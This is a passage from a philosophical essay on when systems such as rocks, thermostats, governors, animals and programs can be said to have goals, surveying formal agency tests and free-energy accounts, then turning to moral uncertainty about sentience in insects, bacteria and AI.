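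They also tested a simple version of the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons. The candidate devices reacted only to their last move and to whatever was directly in front of them, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ different deterministic rules. These were the results:

| Path of the triangle | Probability that it is an agent |
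|---|---|
| Runs in circles | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 8% |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 99.9% |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Over 99.99% |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | Almost 100% |

Most of these results are sensible. The clumsy path scores higher than the direct one partly because it is longer and so provides more evidence, and partly because a simple device could also have produced the direct path. Random movement fits both descriptions badly, so 8% means only that the device description fits slightly better.

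The results also depend heavily on the list of candidates, which Orseau and colleagues had to choose before they could calculate whether something was an agent. The list didn't include avoiding walls, the goal one might attribute to the triangle that follows them. The triangle that changes balloons counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals halfway. When they didn't allow this, its path was far more probable for a device.

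The general version considers every rule and goal that a computer could represent, rather than a short list, but it has to measure the length of each description in some programming language. Changing the language changes each length by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a system as complicated as AlphaGo, but it could easily change whether a rock or a thermostat counts as having a goal.

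If devices aren't penalised for computation time, a device's rule can include a general planner, a procedure that works out the best action for any goal. "Run the planner with the goal of winning at Go" then describes a device. The agent description is shorter only by the length of the planner, so its advantage can never exceed that fixed amount. Penalising devices for computation time removes this limit, but agent descriptions still aren't penalised for the time spent planning, so everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving goals a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ).

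That correction may be reasonable, but we make it because the method would otherwise give the wrong answers, which means we must already know that some things aren't agents. Adjusting a measure until it gives the right results for rocks and people is fine, but its result for a thermostat then depends partly on the adjustment.

McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to this kind of test, and in the companion paper they question whether anyone can distinguish agents from other things in this way even in principle. That goes a little too far, because the theorem rules out only tests that ask nothing more than whether a system is optimal for some goal. Orseau and colleagues also ask how simple the goal is. The theorem does show that their method depends almost entirely on this preference for simplicity. The method assumes that a short description in the chosen language is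 a sign of a real goal, which the mathematics can't justify.

### Restricting the test to limited reasoners

McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality, which means doing as well as possible within one's limits, may help separate good attributions from bad ones, but they have only begun to study it. Their framework allows for limits by comparing a policy only with others in a restricted class, such as policies that need no memory.

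They illustrate this with a version of a well-known puzzle about an absent-minded driver. A motorway has endless identical exits, and the driver needs to leave at the second one but can't remember whether any have gone by. The driver therefore has to behave in the same way at every exit. If the driver continues with probability p and leaves with probability 1 − p, the chance of leaving at the second exit is

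p × (1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2. Tossing a fair coin is therefore the single best strategy for a driver without memory, although a driver who could count to two would succeed every time. So there is a goal that the coin achieves better than anything else that can't remember.

This is a promising way to make sense of behaviour that looks irrational, but it can't rule out attributing a goal to the rock. A policy that beats all others also beats those in any smaller class, so the rock remains uniquely optimal in its world whatever limits we set. Restricting the class can only add to the goals we can attribute to a system, and if the class contains only one policy, that policy is optimal for every goal. The approach therefore assumes we have an independent way to find out a system's limits, such as looking inside it.

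Limits can also prevent attributed beliefs from staying consistent over time. Once the absent-minded driver has passed an exit, the best choice is to leave at the next one, but the driver still tosses a coin. The attribution that fitted at the first exit, once properly updated, no longer fits the driver's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that updating works if the class of policies available to a system lets it follow one policy up to some point and then switch to another. The class of deterministic policies allows this, but the class of memoryless policies doesn't, because a driver who tosses a coin at the first exit and always leaves at the second would have to remember which exit it was.

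To exclude the rock's goal, the limits would have to apply to the beliefs and goals as well as to the policy. For example, we might refuse to credit a system with beliefs too detailed for it to store. McGregor and colleagues mention a related gap in their framework. Someone might believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The framework can't distinguish these beliefs, because both are true in the same circumstances. They suggest that this difference matters for explaining delays and mistakes. A person who has to work out the square will take longer and sometimes get it wrong. A rock never hesitates or makes a mistake on the way to its goal, so it gives us no evidence of this kind, but neither would a perfect and instantaneous agent.

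### Accepting many readings

We could also stop looking for the right attribution. McGregor and colleagues see the multiple possible attributions as a strength of their approach, because they reflect Dennett's idea that taking the intentional stance is a choice. They add that how to take it can also be a choice.

Having several descriptions of the same thing isn't a problem when a simple formula converts one into another, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Economists have a similar result for preferences. If someone's choices between gambles are orderly enough, numbers called utilities can represent what they want, and any two sets of utilities that fit the choices differ only in scale and starting point. McGregor and colleagues point out that their framework seems to have no such result. The imagined worlds that specify a single policy can be very different in character, as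 with the rock's two goals, where no simple formula converts the fatal mistake in one into the wasted raffle ticket in the other.

Dennett accepted that two interpretations of a person could occasionally be equally good, but he thought the pattern was mostly clear. If every permissible attribution is equally good, the pattern is never clear. Consider a woman who walks to the fridge because she wants milk and thinks there is some there. If her behaviour is deterministic, it is also uniquely optimal in a world where doing anything else is punished. To prefer the explanation about milk, we need a criterion besides optimality, such as simplicity, usefulness or what is going on in her head.

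Accepting every reading therefore assumes that we don't need to make this choice, or that our purposes will make it for us. Letting our purposes decide is sensible for someone repairing a heating system. But accepting every reading doesn't support the view that agency is widespread, because it makes agency widespread only by requiring almost nothing of an agent. Someone who thinks that only they act for reasons, and that everything else is mechanism, could still agree that their neighbour and the rock are each optimal for some goal.

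## What separates having a goal from settling into a stable state?

A marble released inside a bowl rolls back and forth, comes to rest at the bottom, and returns there after a nudge. People say it "seeks" the lowest point, and the theorems about optimal policies guarantee that some goal will fit its behavior. Yet most people would say a thermostat comes closer to having a goal than the marble does. Both lead to a stable state, so the difference must lie in how they get there or in what happens when something gets in the way.

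### A thermostat in numbers

Suppose that a room loses heat at 0.1 per hour times the gap between its temperature, T, and the temperature outdoors. A heater adds 3 degrees an hour while it is on. In degrees per hour,

change in T = heating − 0.1 × (T − outdoor temperature)

The thermostat is set to 20°, so it turns the heater on when the room is slightly colder than that and off when the room is slightly warmer. When it is 10° outdoors, a room at 20° loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 degree an hour, and the heater runs a third of the time. At 0° outdoors, the room loses 2 degrees an hour, and the heater runs two thirds of the time. It also runs two thirds of the time on the milder day if someone opens a window and doubles the rate of heat loss. In every case the room stays at about 20°.

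If a timer replaces the thermostat and runs the heater for a third of every hour, whatever the weather, the room still settles at 20° on the 10° day and returns there if someone briefly warms or cools it. On the 0° day, however, it settles at 10°. The room has an attractor with either device, but only the thermostat keeps that attractor at the same temperature when the weather changes, because it runs the heater longer when the room loses heat faster.

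The marble is like the room with the timer. It recovers from a nudge, but a steady wind will push it partway up the side of the bowl and hold it there until the wind stops.

At −15° outdoors the thermostat fails too. A room at 20° would lose 3.5 degrees an hour, more than the heater can supply. The heater runs all the time and the room settles at 15°, where it loses 3 degrees an hour, the most the heater can supply. The attractor is now 15°, although the thermostat is still set to 20°. The heater never switches off at 15°, and the room would climb back to 20° once the weather was milder than −10°. Both facts are evidence that the thermostat's goal isn't 15°, though someone who saw only the temperature might conclude that it was.

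Nothing in the marble corresponds to the thermostat's dial. Turning the dial to 18° changes the temperature at which the room settles without changing the heater or the walls, whereas somebody has to reshape or move the bowl to change where the marble settles. This is a reason to doubt that the marble in the wind is failing in the same way as the thermostat, even though gravity still pulls it towards the bottom.

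Even a passive object can compensate for disturbances. Suppose a more refined heater supplies 0.9 degrees an hour for every degree that the room is below 20°. The room then settles at 19° when it is 10° outdoors, and at 18° when it is 0°. Now suppose an otherwise identical room has no heater, but one wall touches an enormous tank of water at 20°, and heat comes through that wall at 0.9 degrees an hour for every degree of difference. As long as the weather is cold, the two rooms obey the same equation, so if they start at the same temperature, they stay at the same temperature. The tank compensates for cold weather exactly as well as the heater does, but it has no sensor or switch, and nobody would say it was trying to keep the room warm.

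A record of a room's temperature can't show whether there is a goal behind it. A room heated by a thermostat-controlled system differs in its mechanism from one that simply settles at a stable temperature. In the thermostat, a small metal strip bends to control a much larger supply of energy from elsewhere. Even if this amounts to a goal, the goal may belong to whoever set the dial and not to the thermostat.

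### Purpose as negative feedback

The best-known attempt to define goals by this kind of control came out of the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device had to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when the shell arrived. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they turned what they had learned into a general account of purpose in animals and machines.

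In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define behaviour broadly as any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that an observer could detect from outside. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes straight from outside, as when somebody throws a stone. Only active behaviour can be purposeful, which excludes a marble's rolling because it is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else.

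"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls purposeful behaviour teleological if negative feedback controls it, which means that the remaining distance from the goal governs what the thing does next. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is one example. A clock doesn't qualify, however orderly it is, because it isn't moving towards a final condition. A snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological in this sense, because the snake strikes too fast to correct its aim on the way.

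This definition answered an old objection to teleology, that it seemed to require a future event, such as the torpedo hitting the ship, to cause what happened earlier. Feedback requires only the present error. The definition also led Rosenblueth and colleagues to propose that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. A machine that chases a moving light and corrects too strongly will swing further past it each time. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum lift a glass of water, their hand swings more and more widely as it gets near the mouth.

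A thermostat fits the definition well, but the tank of water may fit it too. If the tank counts as part of the system, the system supplies its own stored energy, and the remaining temperature gap controls how fast the heat flows. Objecting that heat seeping through a wall isn't a signal doesn't rule out the tank, because Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately ignore internal structure and look only at inputs and outputs, which don't distinguish the heater from the tank.

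### Taylor's objection and the possibility of error

The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in 1950 that the definition was far too broad, and the words "may be interpreted" make it easy to find counterexamples. A car that runs out of petrol outside a church has supplied its own energy and reached a definite correlation in space with the church, even if nobody meant to go there. Rosenblueth and colleagues had admitted that the wording was vague, but defended it by arguing that when I reach for a glass, I choose the purpose and my muscles carry out the details, so the purpose of a voluntary action is a physiological fact and not merely somebody's interpretation. This is plausible for people, but it doesn't settle whether a car has a purpose.

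Taylor also pointed out that people don't have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are after, and that they can pursue things that are absent or don't exist. Someone who hunts through a drawer for keys that are at the office is pursuing a goal but receives no signal from the keys. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950).

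Searching for keys that aren't there is a serious problem for an account of goals based on a homing torpedo, but less of a problem for one based on a thermostat. The heater runs even if the room has never been at 20° and the night is too cold for it to get there, because the heater is controlled by the thermostat's setting, which exists whether or not the room ever matches it.

This suggests that a system has a goal only if it can go wrong. Coffee can't cool to the wrong temperature. A thermostat can apparently go wrong in two ways. It can fail to reach its setting, as at −15°, or it can respond to misleading information, like the control of McCarthy's electric blanket when placed on a radiator. Similarly, a lamp under the thermostat's sensor keeps the heater off, so the room gets cold.

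A thermostat misled by a nearby lamp makes an error only if its goal concerns the temperature of the room rather than that of the sensor. The physics of its metal strip fits both descriptions equally well, and people choose the room because they bought the thermostat to control the room's temperature. So the possibility of error can't be the test for having a goal, because we have to know what the goal is before we can call anything an error. Unlike the thermostat, a person who discovers that the lamp is affecting the reading will usually move it.

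### Does the goal have to be represented inside?

Perhaps a system must represent a goal internally to have one. Finding out whether it does requires looking at how the system works. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, calls this an architectural approach and compares it to a physiologist's. He contrasts it with a behavioural approach, like that of a field biologist who meets a new species and can only watch it. The tank and the heater are a good reason to prefer the architectural approach.

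The usual test case is the Watt governor, which kept steam engines running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two metal balls on hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. As it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor controls the engine's speed without representing anything. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, and calculate an adjustment. The governor has no such steps, because the arms and the engine continuously affect each other.

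Van Gelder's critics replied that the angle of the governor's arms stands in for the engine's speed, which is why connecting it to the valve is useful. According to *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, most of the resistance to this reply comes from the fact that the governor's parts all interact by force. That seems a poor reason, since the strip in a thermostat also works by pushing.

Even if the governor represents the engine's speed, it doesn't obviously represent the goal. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) sets out the standard equations, in which the engine settles at a speed proportional to 1/√load. If the load doubles, the engine slows to about 71% of its former speed, whereas with a fixed valve it would keep slowing until it stopped. But no part of the governor corresponds to the desired speed as the thermostat's dial corresponds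 to 20°, because the speed depends jointly on the load, the length of the arms and the gears. If having a goal requires something inside the system to stand for it, the thermostat just about qualifies, but the governor and the marble don't. Bacteria don't seem to qualify either, unless some molecule in them plays the part of the dial.

One could require more than an adjustable setting for something to count as having a goal. A stricter standard would require what Dung calls goal-directed control, in which a creature represents how good various outcomes would be and, separately, which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses both to decide what to do. He contrasts this with habitual control, in which a creature repeats an action because it has learned that the action tends to work in a certain situation. He doubts that anyone knows how common goal-directed control is among animals. A thermostat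 lacks it because, although it may represent the temperature and the setting, it doesn't represent the fact that the heater warms the room.

### Learning, and a stake in staying alive

Fred Dretske, writing in the 1980s and 1990s, granted that the metal strip in a thermostat carries information about temperature and that its bending turns on the heater. He then asked why the bending has that effect. The answer is that an engineer connected the strip to the heater because the strip's bending depends on temperature. The information explains what the engineer did, so the reason for the arrangement is the engineer's.

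A young jay eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids anything with those markings. A state of the jay's brain that registers orange and black wings now controls what the jay does. It gained that control because of what it registers, through the jay's own experience and without anyone else arranging it. On Dretske's view, this makes the jay's behaviour its own in a way that the thermostat's can never be.

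Dung uses the same idea for the higher levels of autonomy. If a system has most of its dispositions from the start, its designer still largely controls what it does. Cats do well by this standard because they acquire new preferences over their lives. The condition excludes the marble, the thermostat and the governor, and it admits many animals and some computer programs. It also excludes a newly hatched turtle crawling towards the sea, which looks more like an agent than most things do. The condition also makes agency depend on the past. If someone copied everything the jay had learned into a second jay, the second would avoid monarchs exactly as the first does, but for a while none of this behaviour would count as its own.

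Hans Jonas made a different objection to cybernetics in the 1950s. He distinguished having a purpose from serving one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose but has none of its own, because it doesn't matter to the torpedo whether it hits anything. Jonas thought that feedback explains how a creature reaches its goal but not why it has one, and that metabolism explains why. Unlike a machine, which exists whether or not it is running, an organism has to keep taking in material and energy to exist, so what happens next matters to it.

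If only a system that must keep itself going can have a goal, some of the other results reverse. A bacterium qualifies even if it never learns anything, while the thermostat and the best chess program do not. The condition is attractive because it explains what a goal belongs to. But it isn't sufficient, because a candle flame also lasts only as long as it takes in material, and it draws in the air it needs. Jonas's defenders could add that an organism does different things in different conditions to keep itself going, while a flame just burns whatever reaches it. That seems right, but it makes compensating for disturbances part of the definition again.

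Not every goal serves survival, either. People go on hunger strike, and salmon swim upstream to breed and then die. Jonas only needs the creature to be the kind of thing that has something at stake. It can then presumably acquire goals unrelated to staying alive. But it is then unclear why a machine with nothing at stake couldn't acquire them too. If the answer is that nothing would matter to the machine, then Jonas's condition requires something like feeling. Jonas was willing to attribute a trace of inwardness to all living things.

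### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed a theory on which staying in existence is already a kind of inference. Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, describes it as a framework for understanding living, self-organising systems and how they relate to their surroundings. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Anything that lasts has a boundary. The surroundings affect the inside only through some boundary states, which the theory calls sensory, and the inside affects the surroundings only through others, which it calls active. Together these form a Markov blanket. Someone who knew the state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.
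2. Lasting means returning again and again to a small range of states. A fish, for example, is nearly always in water.
3. So the thing mostly has sensory states that are probable for a thing of its kind, and it avoids surprising ones.
4. Because the inside and the outside are linked through the blanket, the inner states come to match, on average, what is going on outside. An observer can therefore describe them as the thing's best guess about its surroundings, and its actions as attempts to keep its sensory states unsurprising.

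Free energy is a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, so reducing it keeps surprise down. Under simplifying assumptions it becomes a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. For a thermostat with a single sensor, one could write

F = ½ × [a × (reading − estimate)² + b × (estimate − 20)²]

where *a* is how much the system trusts its sensor and *b* is how strongly it expects 20°. If the sensor reads 17° and both weights are 1, the estimate that makes F smallest is 18.5°. Adjusting the estimate corresponds to perception. But if *b* is enormous, the estimate stays at 20°, and F is ½ × 3² = 4.5. The only way to reduce it then is to change the reading. Warming the room to 19° brings F down to 0.5, and this corresponds to action. On this description the thermostat never wants 20°. It is stubbornly convinced that the room is at 20° and acts until the evidence agrees.

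The worry is that the marble fits this description too. In syrup, it would slide slowly to the bottom and stop. Half the square of its distance from the bottom would fall steadily, so one could describe the marble as expecting to be at the bottom and acting to reduce the error.

### The critics of the principle

Baltieri and colleagues made this worry concrete with the Watt governor, which they chose because philosophers often use it as an example of a system without representations. They modelled the engine "from the perspective of a governor" that observes the angle of its arms, expects a certain angle, and acts on the valve to make the two match. They then assumed an expectation so strong that the estimate goes straight to the expected angle, much as with a very large *b* for the thermostat. With suitable constants, reducing the prediction error gives exactly the standard equation for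 the engine's speed near its equilibrium.

The governor behaves as if it were inferring and predicting, but Baltieri and colleagues say that looking for the model inside it would be a category mistake. The uncertainties in the model belong to the person describing the engine, and the very strong expectation is an assumption they made to get the right answer. Baltieri and colleagues note that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They conclude that the mathematics is useful for describing systems but may explain little about minds if virtually everything fits it.

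Bruineberg and Baltieri developed the complaint with two other philosophers in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. A Markov blanket was originally a feature of a statistical model, used to identify which variables a researcher can ignore. Friston's followers often treat it as a real boundary, like a cell membrane or the edge of a mind. The critics argue that mathematics alone can't show that a blanket in a model is a real boundary. Scientists who use a model to make inferences about a bacterium are making a further claim if they say that the bacterium itself contains a model and makes inferences with it.

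Supporters of the free energy principle can accept the distinction and try to use it. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a response to that paper, separates *being* a model from *having* one. To an observer, the Watt governor is a model of its engine, while a brain may have a model, which it could use to imagine things that aren't happening. We are entitled to say that a system has a model if that assumption leads to new predictions we can test. This standard is sensible, but it means we can no longer tell whether something has a mind or a goal from whether it minimises free energy, as the principle seemed to allow. We need a separate experiment to find out.

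A criticism in the opposite direction came in 2022, when Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley studied some of the simplest systems the principle should cover. These have a few parts that affect one another weakly and in proportion to their states, plus some random noise. They found that the required blanket exists only for a very narrow range of these systems. To qualify, a system's effects on its surroundings must be symmetric with their effects on it, which is rarely true of living things. They also found a gap in the fourth step above, which treats the way a system's average state changes as if it were the average of the ways the system changes. These can differ. For example, the average position of people at a party may hardly change all evening, but you can't use that to predict where any one person will move next.

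The principle fits everything or almost nothing, depending on which of two versions is used. If an observer can choose the model freely, it fits both the governor and the marble. If the system's own physics has to supply the blanket and the inference, even very simple systems usually don't qualify, and there is no general guarantee that a cat does. The first version doesn't separate goals from stable states, and nobody has shown that the second separates them correctly.

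### Would it act differently if its effects changed?

A more promising approach looks at causes. When a mouse runs left because the cheese is on the left, the effect of running left is part of the reason it does so. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start with a causal model of a system and its real surroundings. They then measure how much better one can predict the system's choices by assuming it is trying, more or less competently, to bring about some result than by assuming it chooses at random.

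In their example the cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Someone who guesses at random gives each choice a probability of ½, and the logarithm of ½ is about −0.69. The best prediction based on the goal gives the right direction a probability of 0.8, and its average logarithm is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that wandered at random would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores 0 for any result it can't affect. So we can't give a rock a positive score by inventing a world in which its behaviour matters, because the causal model is supposed to describe the world the rock is in.

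If we treat each of the thermostat's decisions as a choice between on and off, it always makes the right one and scores 0.69. The marble gets the same score if we treat its direction as a choice between left and right and its height as the result, because it always rolls downhill. But rolling uphill was never an option for the marble, and it is in the calculation only because we included it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make similar points in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They imagine a stone in place of the mouse, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, and argue that whether either counts as having a goal depends on how one sets up the model. They also point out that the mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, which are hard to tell apart in a small maze, and that if there are two mice, one might walk away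 from the cheese as a bluff. They conclude that a score of this kind measures only how well a model fits a system. The score does depend on the model, but that doesn't make it arbitrary, because we can sometimes show that one model is worse than another, as with a model in which marbles can choose to roll uphill.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that the measure scores a system that reliably does the worst possible thing as highly as one that does the best, although they explain how to add a minus sign. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler that removes 3 degrees an hour, when it is 10° outdoors and the room is a little below 20°. The thermostat turns the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on, so the room cools toward −20°. Without the minus sign, the thermostat's score is still 0.69.

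Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count something as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will stop the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their own mouse stands on ice between two squares. It ends up on the side it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

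0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of ending up on the right is 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the side it chose only a quarter of the time, trying to go left gives it the better chance of ending up on the right. A mouse that has had time to learn about the ice will then start trying to go left in order to go right, which is strong evidence that it is after something on the right.

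The method can also show what the mouse is after. Suppose the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets any cheese. If the mouse then stops caring how slippery the ice is, it wanted to be on the right only to get the cheese. The same kind of experiment would show whether somebody cares about the room or about the sensor.

The marble fails the test because, when glued to the side of the bowl, it presses downhill just as before, although pressing no longer moves it. The thermostat fails too, as Kenton and colleagues say, because it doesn't adapt when the heater starts cooling the room. A person in charge of the switch would soon turn the machine off and put up with 10°. Bacteria tested individually probably fail as well, since a bacterium whose propeller worked backwards would presumably keep swimming away from its food.

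Whether the thermostat adapts, though, depends on how its policy is described. If the heater loses half its power, the thermostat runs it for two thirds of the time on a 10° day instead of one third. A policy of "on below 20°, off above" hasn't changed, but a policy defined as the share of each hour that the heater runs has, because that share rises to make up for the lost power. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables and how finely they are described. The cooler is a harder test than the weak heater because no single rule about when to switch on works for both heating and cooling.

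Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much of its history one includes. Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat together with the process that created it does count, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known the machine would cool the room. They think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them, which is close to what Dretske said about the engineer. But a marble run also has a maker, who would have built it the other way up if marbles rolled uphill. The marble in the bowl is different because, as far as anyone knows, the bowl's maker did not design it with marbles in mind.

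## Should uncertainty about other minds widen moral concern?

A farmer deciding whether to spray a field has to act without knowing whether insects have minds, because none of the tests for minds or goals gives a definite answer about them. Spraying may hurt millions of insects, or it may be no worse for them than being switched off is for a thermostat. Several moral philosophers think this kind of doubt should make us more willing to attribute minds, because wrongly denying a mind may do more harm than wrongly granting one. Scientists, by contrast, usually refrain from making claims they doubt.

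Their argument is about moral standing, which something has if it matters for its own sake, as a person does. People may have a duty not to slash a painting, but they owe this to those who care about it. Most philosophers in this debate accept that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is enough for moral standing. Sentience requires more than experience, so the imagined creature that only ever feels a faint, neutral warmth isn't sentient.

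### Which mistake is worse?

Boiling a lobster alive in the mistaken belief that it feels nothing may cause terrible pain, while stunning a lobster that feels nothing only wastes a few minutes. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, holds that treating a subject as an object is generally worse than treating an object as a subject, though the second mistake is still bad if it leads people to put objects ahead of subjects. Jonathan Birch makes a similar argument in *The Edge of Sentience*, which opens with the case of Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors wrongly assumed that she was unconscious and for months intubated her without sedation.

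Sebo also appeals to history. He writes that fifty years ago many experts believed only humans are sentient, and that they have since come to include other mammals, then other vertebrates, and now many invertebrates. He infers that people are probably still excluding some sentient beings. That is reasonable, but the history doesn't show how much further to extend moral concern. People have also stopped attributing minds to some things, such as lightning, and few people consider that a moral mistake.

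Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, doubt that granting moral status too widely is generally a worse mistake than granting it too narrowly, or the reverse. They imagine a runaway trolley that will kill either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour. Which choice is more cautious depends on how much ants feel, which nobody knows. They add that caution can also favour protecting liberty, because a government that bans a kind of fishing in case fish feel pain is restricting people who certainly have interests. John Danaher goes further in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds* and argues that granting moral status too widely may be the greater risk, although he is more open to people forming relationships with artificial beings.

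The case for stunning the lobster is strong because little would be lost if it turned out to have no mind. When protecting a being that may not have a mind would seriously harm a person, the argument requires some way to weigh that harm against the possible benefit to the being.

### Three rules for acting in doubt

Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three rules for dealing with a being that may or may not be sentient:

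- The **incautionary principle** permits us to treat it as non-sentient.
- The **precautionary principle** requires us to treat it as sentient.
- The **expected value principle** requires us to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

An example with invented figures shows how the rules differ. You can save either a dog or a tank of snails from a flood, but not both. You are sure that the dog is sentient. You give the snails a 5% chance of being sentient, and you think a sentient snail would matter a hundredth as much as the dog. The table shows what each rule recommends, with the snails' total value in brackets, counting the dog as 1.

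| Number of snails | Incautionary | Precautionary | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Dog (0) | Dog (0.5) | Dog (0.025) |
| 1,000 | Dog (0) | Snails (10) | Dog (0.5) |
| 10,000 | Dog (0) | Snails (100) | Snails (5) |

The incautionary principle permits ignoring any number of snails. The precautionary principle treats a 5% chance of sentience the same as a 95% chance. Sebo concludes that the precautionary and expected value principles are both more plausible than the incautionary one.

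Worse still, if any doubt at all is enough to trigger the incautionary principle, it would permit me to treat everyone else as an object, because I am certain only of my own mind. This is moral solipsism, the view that only my own experiences matter morally. A moral solipsist needn't deny that other people have minds, only claim that doubt about their minds is a good enough excuse to disregard them. Torturing a stranger would then be wrong only if it made my own life worse, and I couldn't owe anyone an apology.

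The expected value principle gives a moral solipsist a reason to care about other people without first proving that they have minds. Suppose I think there is only a 1% chance that anyone else feels anything, and I can spare either myself or two hundred other people the same pain. The expected number of pains I prevent is 1 if I spare myself and 200 × 0.01 = 2 if I spare the others. The same reasoning applies to things other than people that have some chance of feeling pain, if there are enough of them.

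### Birch's threshold

According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's account of his book, Birch starts by asking whether something is a "sentience candidate" rather than with a calculation. The evidence must show a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore. It must also be detailed enough for them to identify what might harm the creature and to design and assess precautions. If something is a candidate, anyone whose decisions might make it suffer has to consider which precautions would be proportionate. Birch would leave that judgement to panels of citizens.

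His candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and adult insects. AI systems could qualify if they had the computational features that certain theories associate with sentience. He classes spiders, insect larvae and nematode worms only as priorities for further research, and plants as neither candidates nor research priorities.

Birch gives a lot of weight to behaviour in which an animal compares risks with opportunities. Hermit crabs, for example, trade off the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would lose by fleeing. Birch infers that the crab represents how much the shell is worth. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that the changing states of a dynamical system might explain such a trade-off without any representation. Even if the crab represents the shell's value, it may do so unconsciously, as a chess program does when it weighs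 the loss of a bishop against a stronger position.

Critics also question where Birch draws the line. He dismisses the view that all living things are sentient as speculative, but his case for insects relies partly on the idea that certain central brain structures are enough for sentience, which many theorists also reject. A spider might be as sentient as a beetle but fall below his threshold because fewer people have studied spiders. This is a real problem, though Birch reduces it by making neglected animals a research priority and asking panels to revisit their decisions when new evidence appears.

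### Following the numbers down

Without some threshold, the most numerous things tend to dominate the calculation. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong illustrate this by supposing that insects are 10% likely to have a millionth of the sentience of a human. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so a panel that represented every species in proportion to its expected sentience would give insects about a hundred representatives for each one it gave humans.

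Much smaller chances can have the same effect. Earth has roughly 10³⁰ bacteria and 10¹⁰ humans. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a one-in-a-million chance that bacteria are sentient, and that a sentient bacterium would matter a trillionth as much as a person. The expected value of all bacteria, in units of one person, is

10³⁰ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10¹²

This is a hundred times the total for humanity, although bacteria are almost certainly not sentient on these figures.

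Brian Tomasik's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, published on Reducing Suffering, extends this reasoning to particles. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms. If each had more than 10⁻⁷⁰ times as much sentience as a person, atoms would have more in total than humanity does. Tomasik thinks it is hard to justify giving atoms a weight of exactly zero, because the same abstract descriptions apply to simple and complex things. For example, a hand jerking back from a stove and two protons repelling each other can both be described as something encountering a certain condition and withdrawing.

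Most people would answer that a reflex isn't conscious either. Tomasik replies that a burn becomes more conscious as it has more effects in the brain, and that the repulsion might also affect many things around it and leave lasting traces, like memories. But a landslide has many lasting effects too, and they don't seem to be a reason to think it feels pain.

The numbers become far more lopsided in the long run. Tomasik generously assumes that minds will survive for 10²⁰⁰ years, but says that tiny energy fluctuations in empty space might continue for 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10⁵⁶ years before one of them starts a new big bang. Unless these fluctuations have almost no moral weight, everything that intelligent creatures ever feel makes no noticeable difference to the total. He notes that the physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues have proposed that such fluctuations may not happen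 at all once space has settled down.

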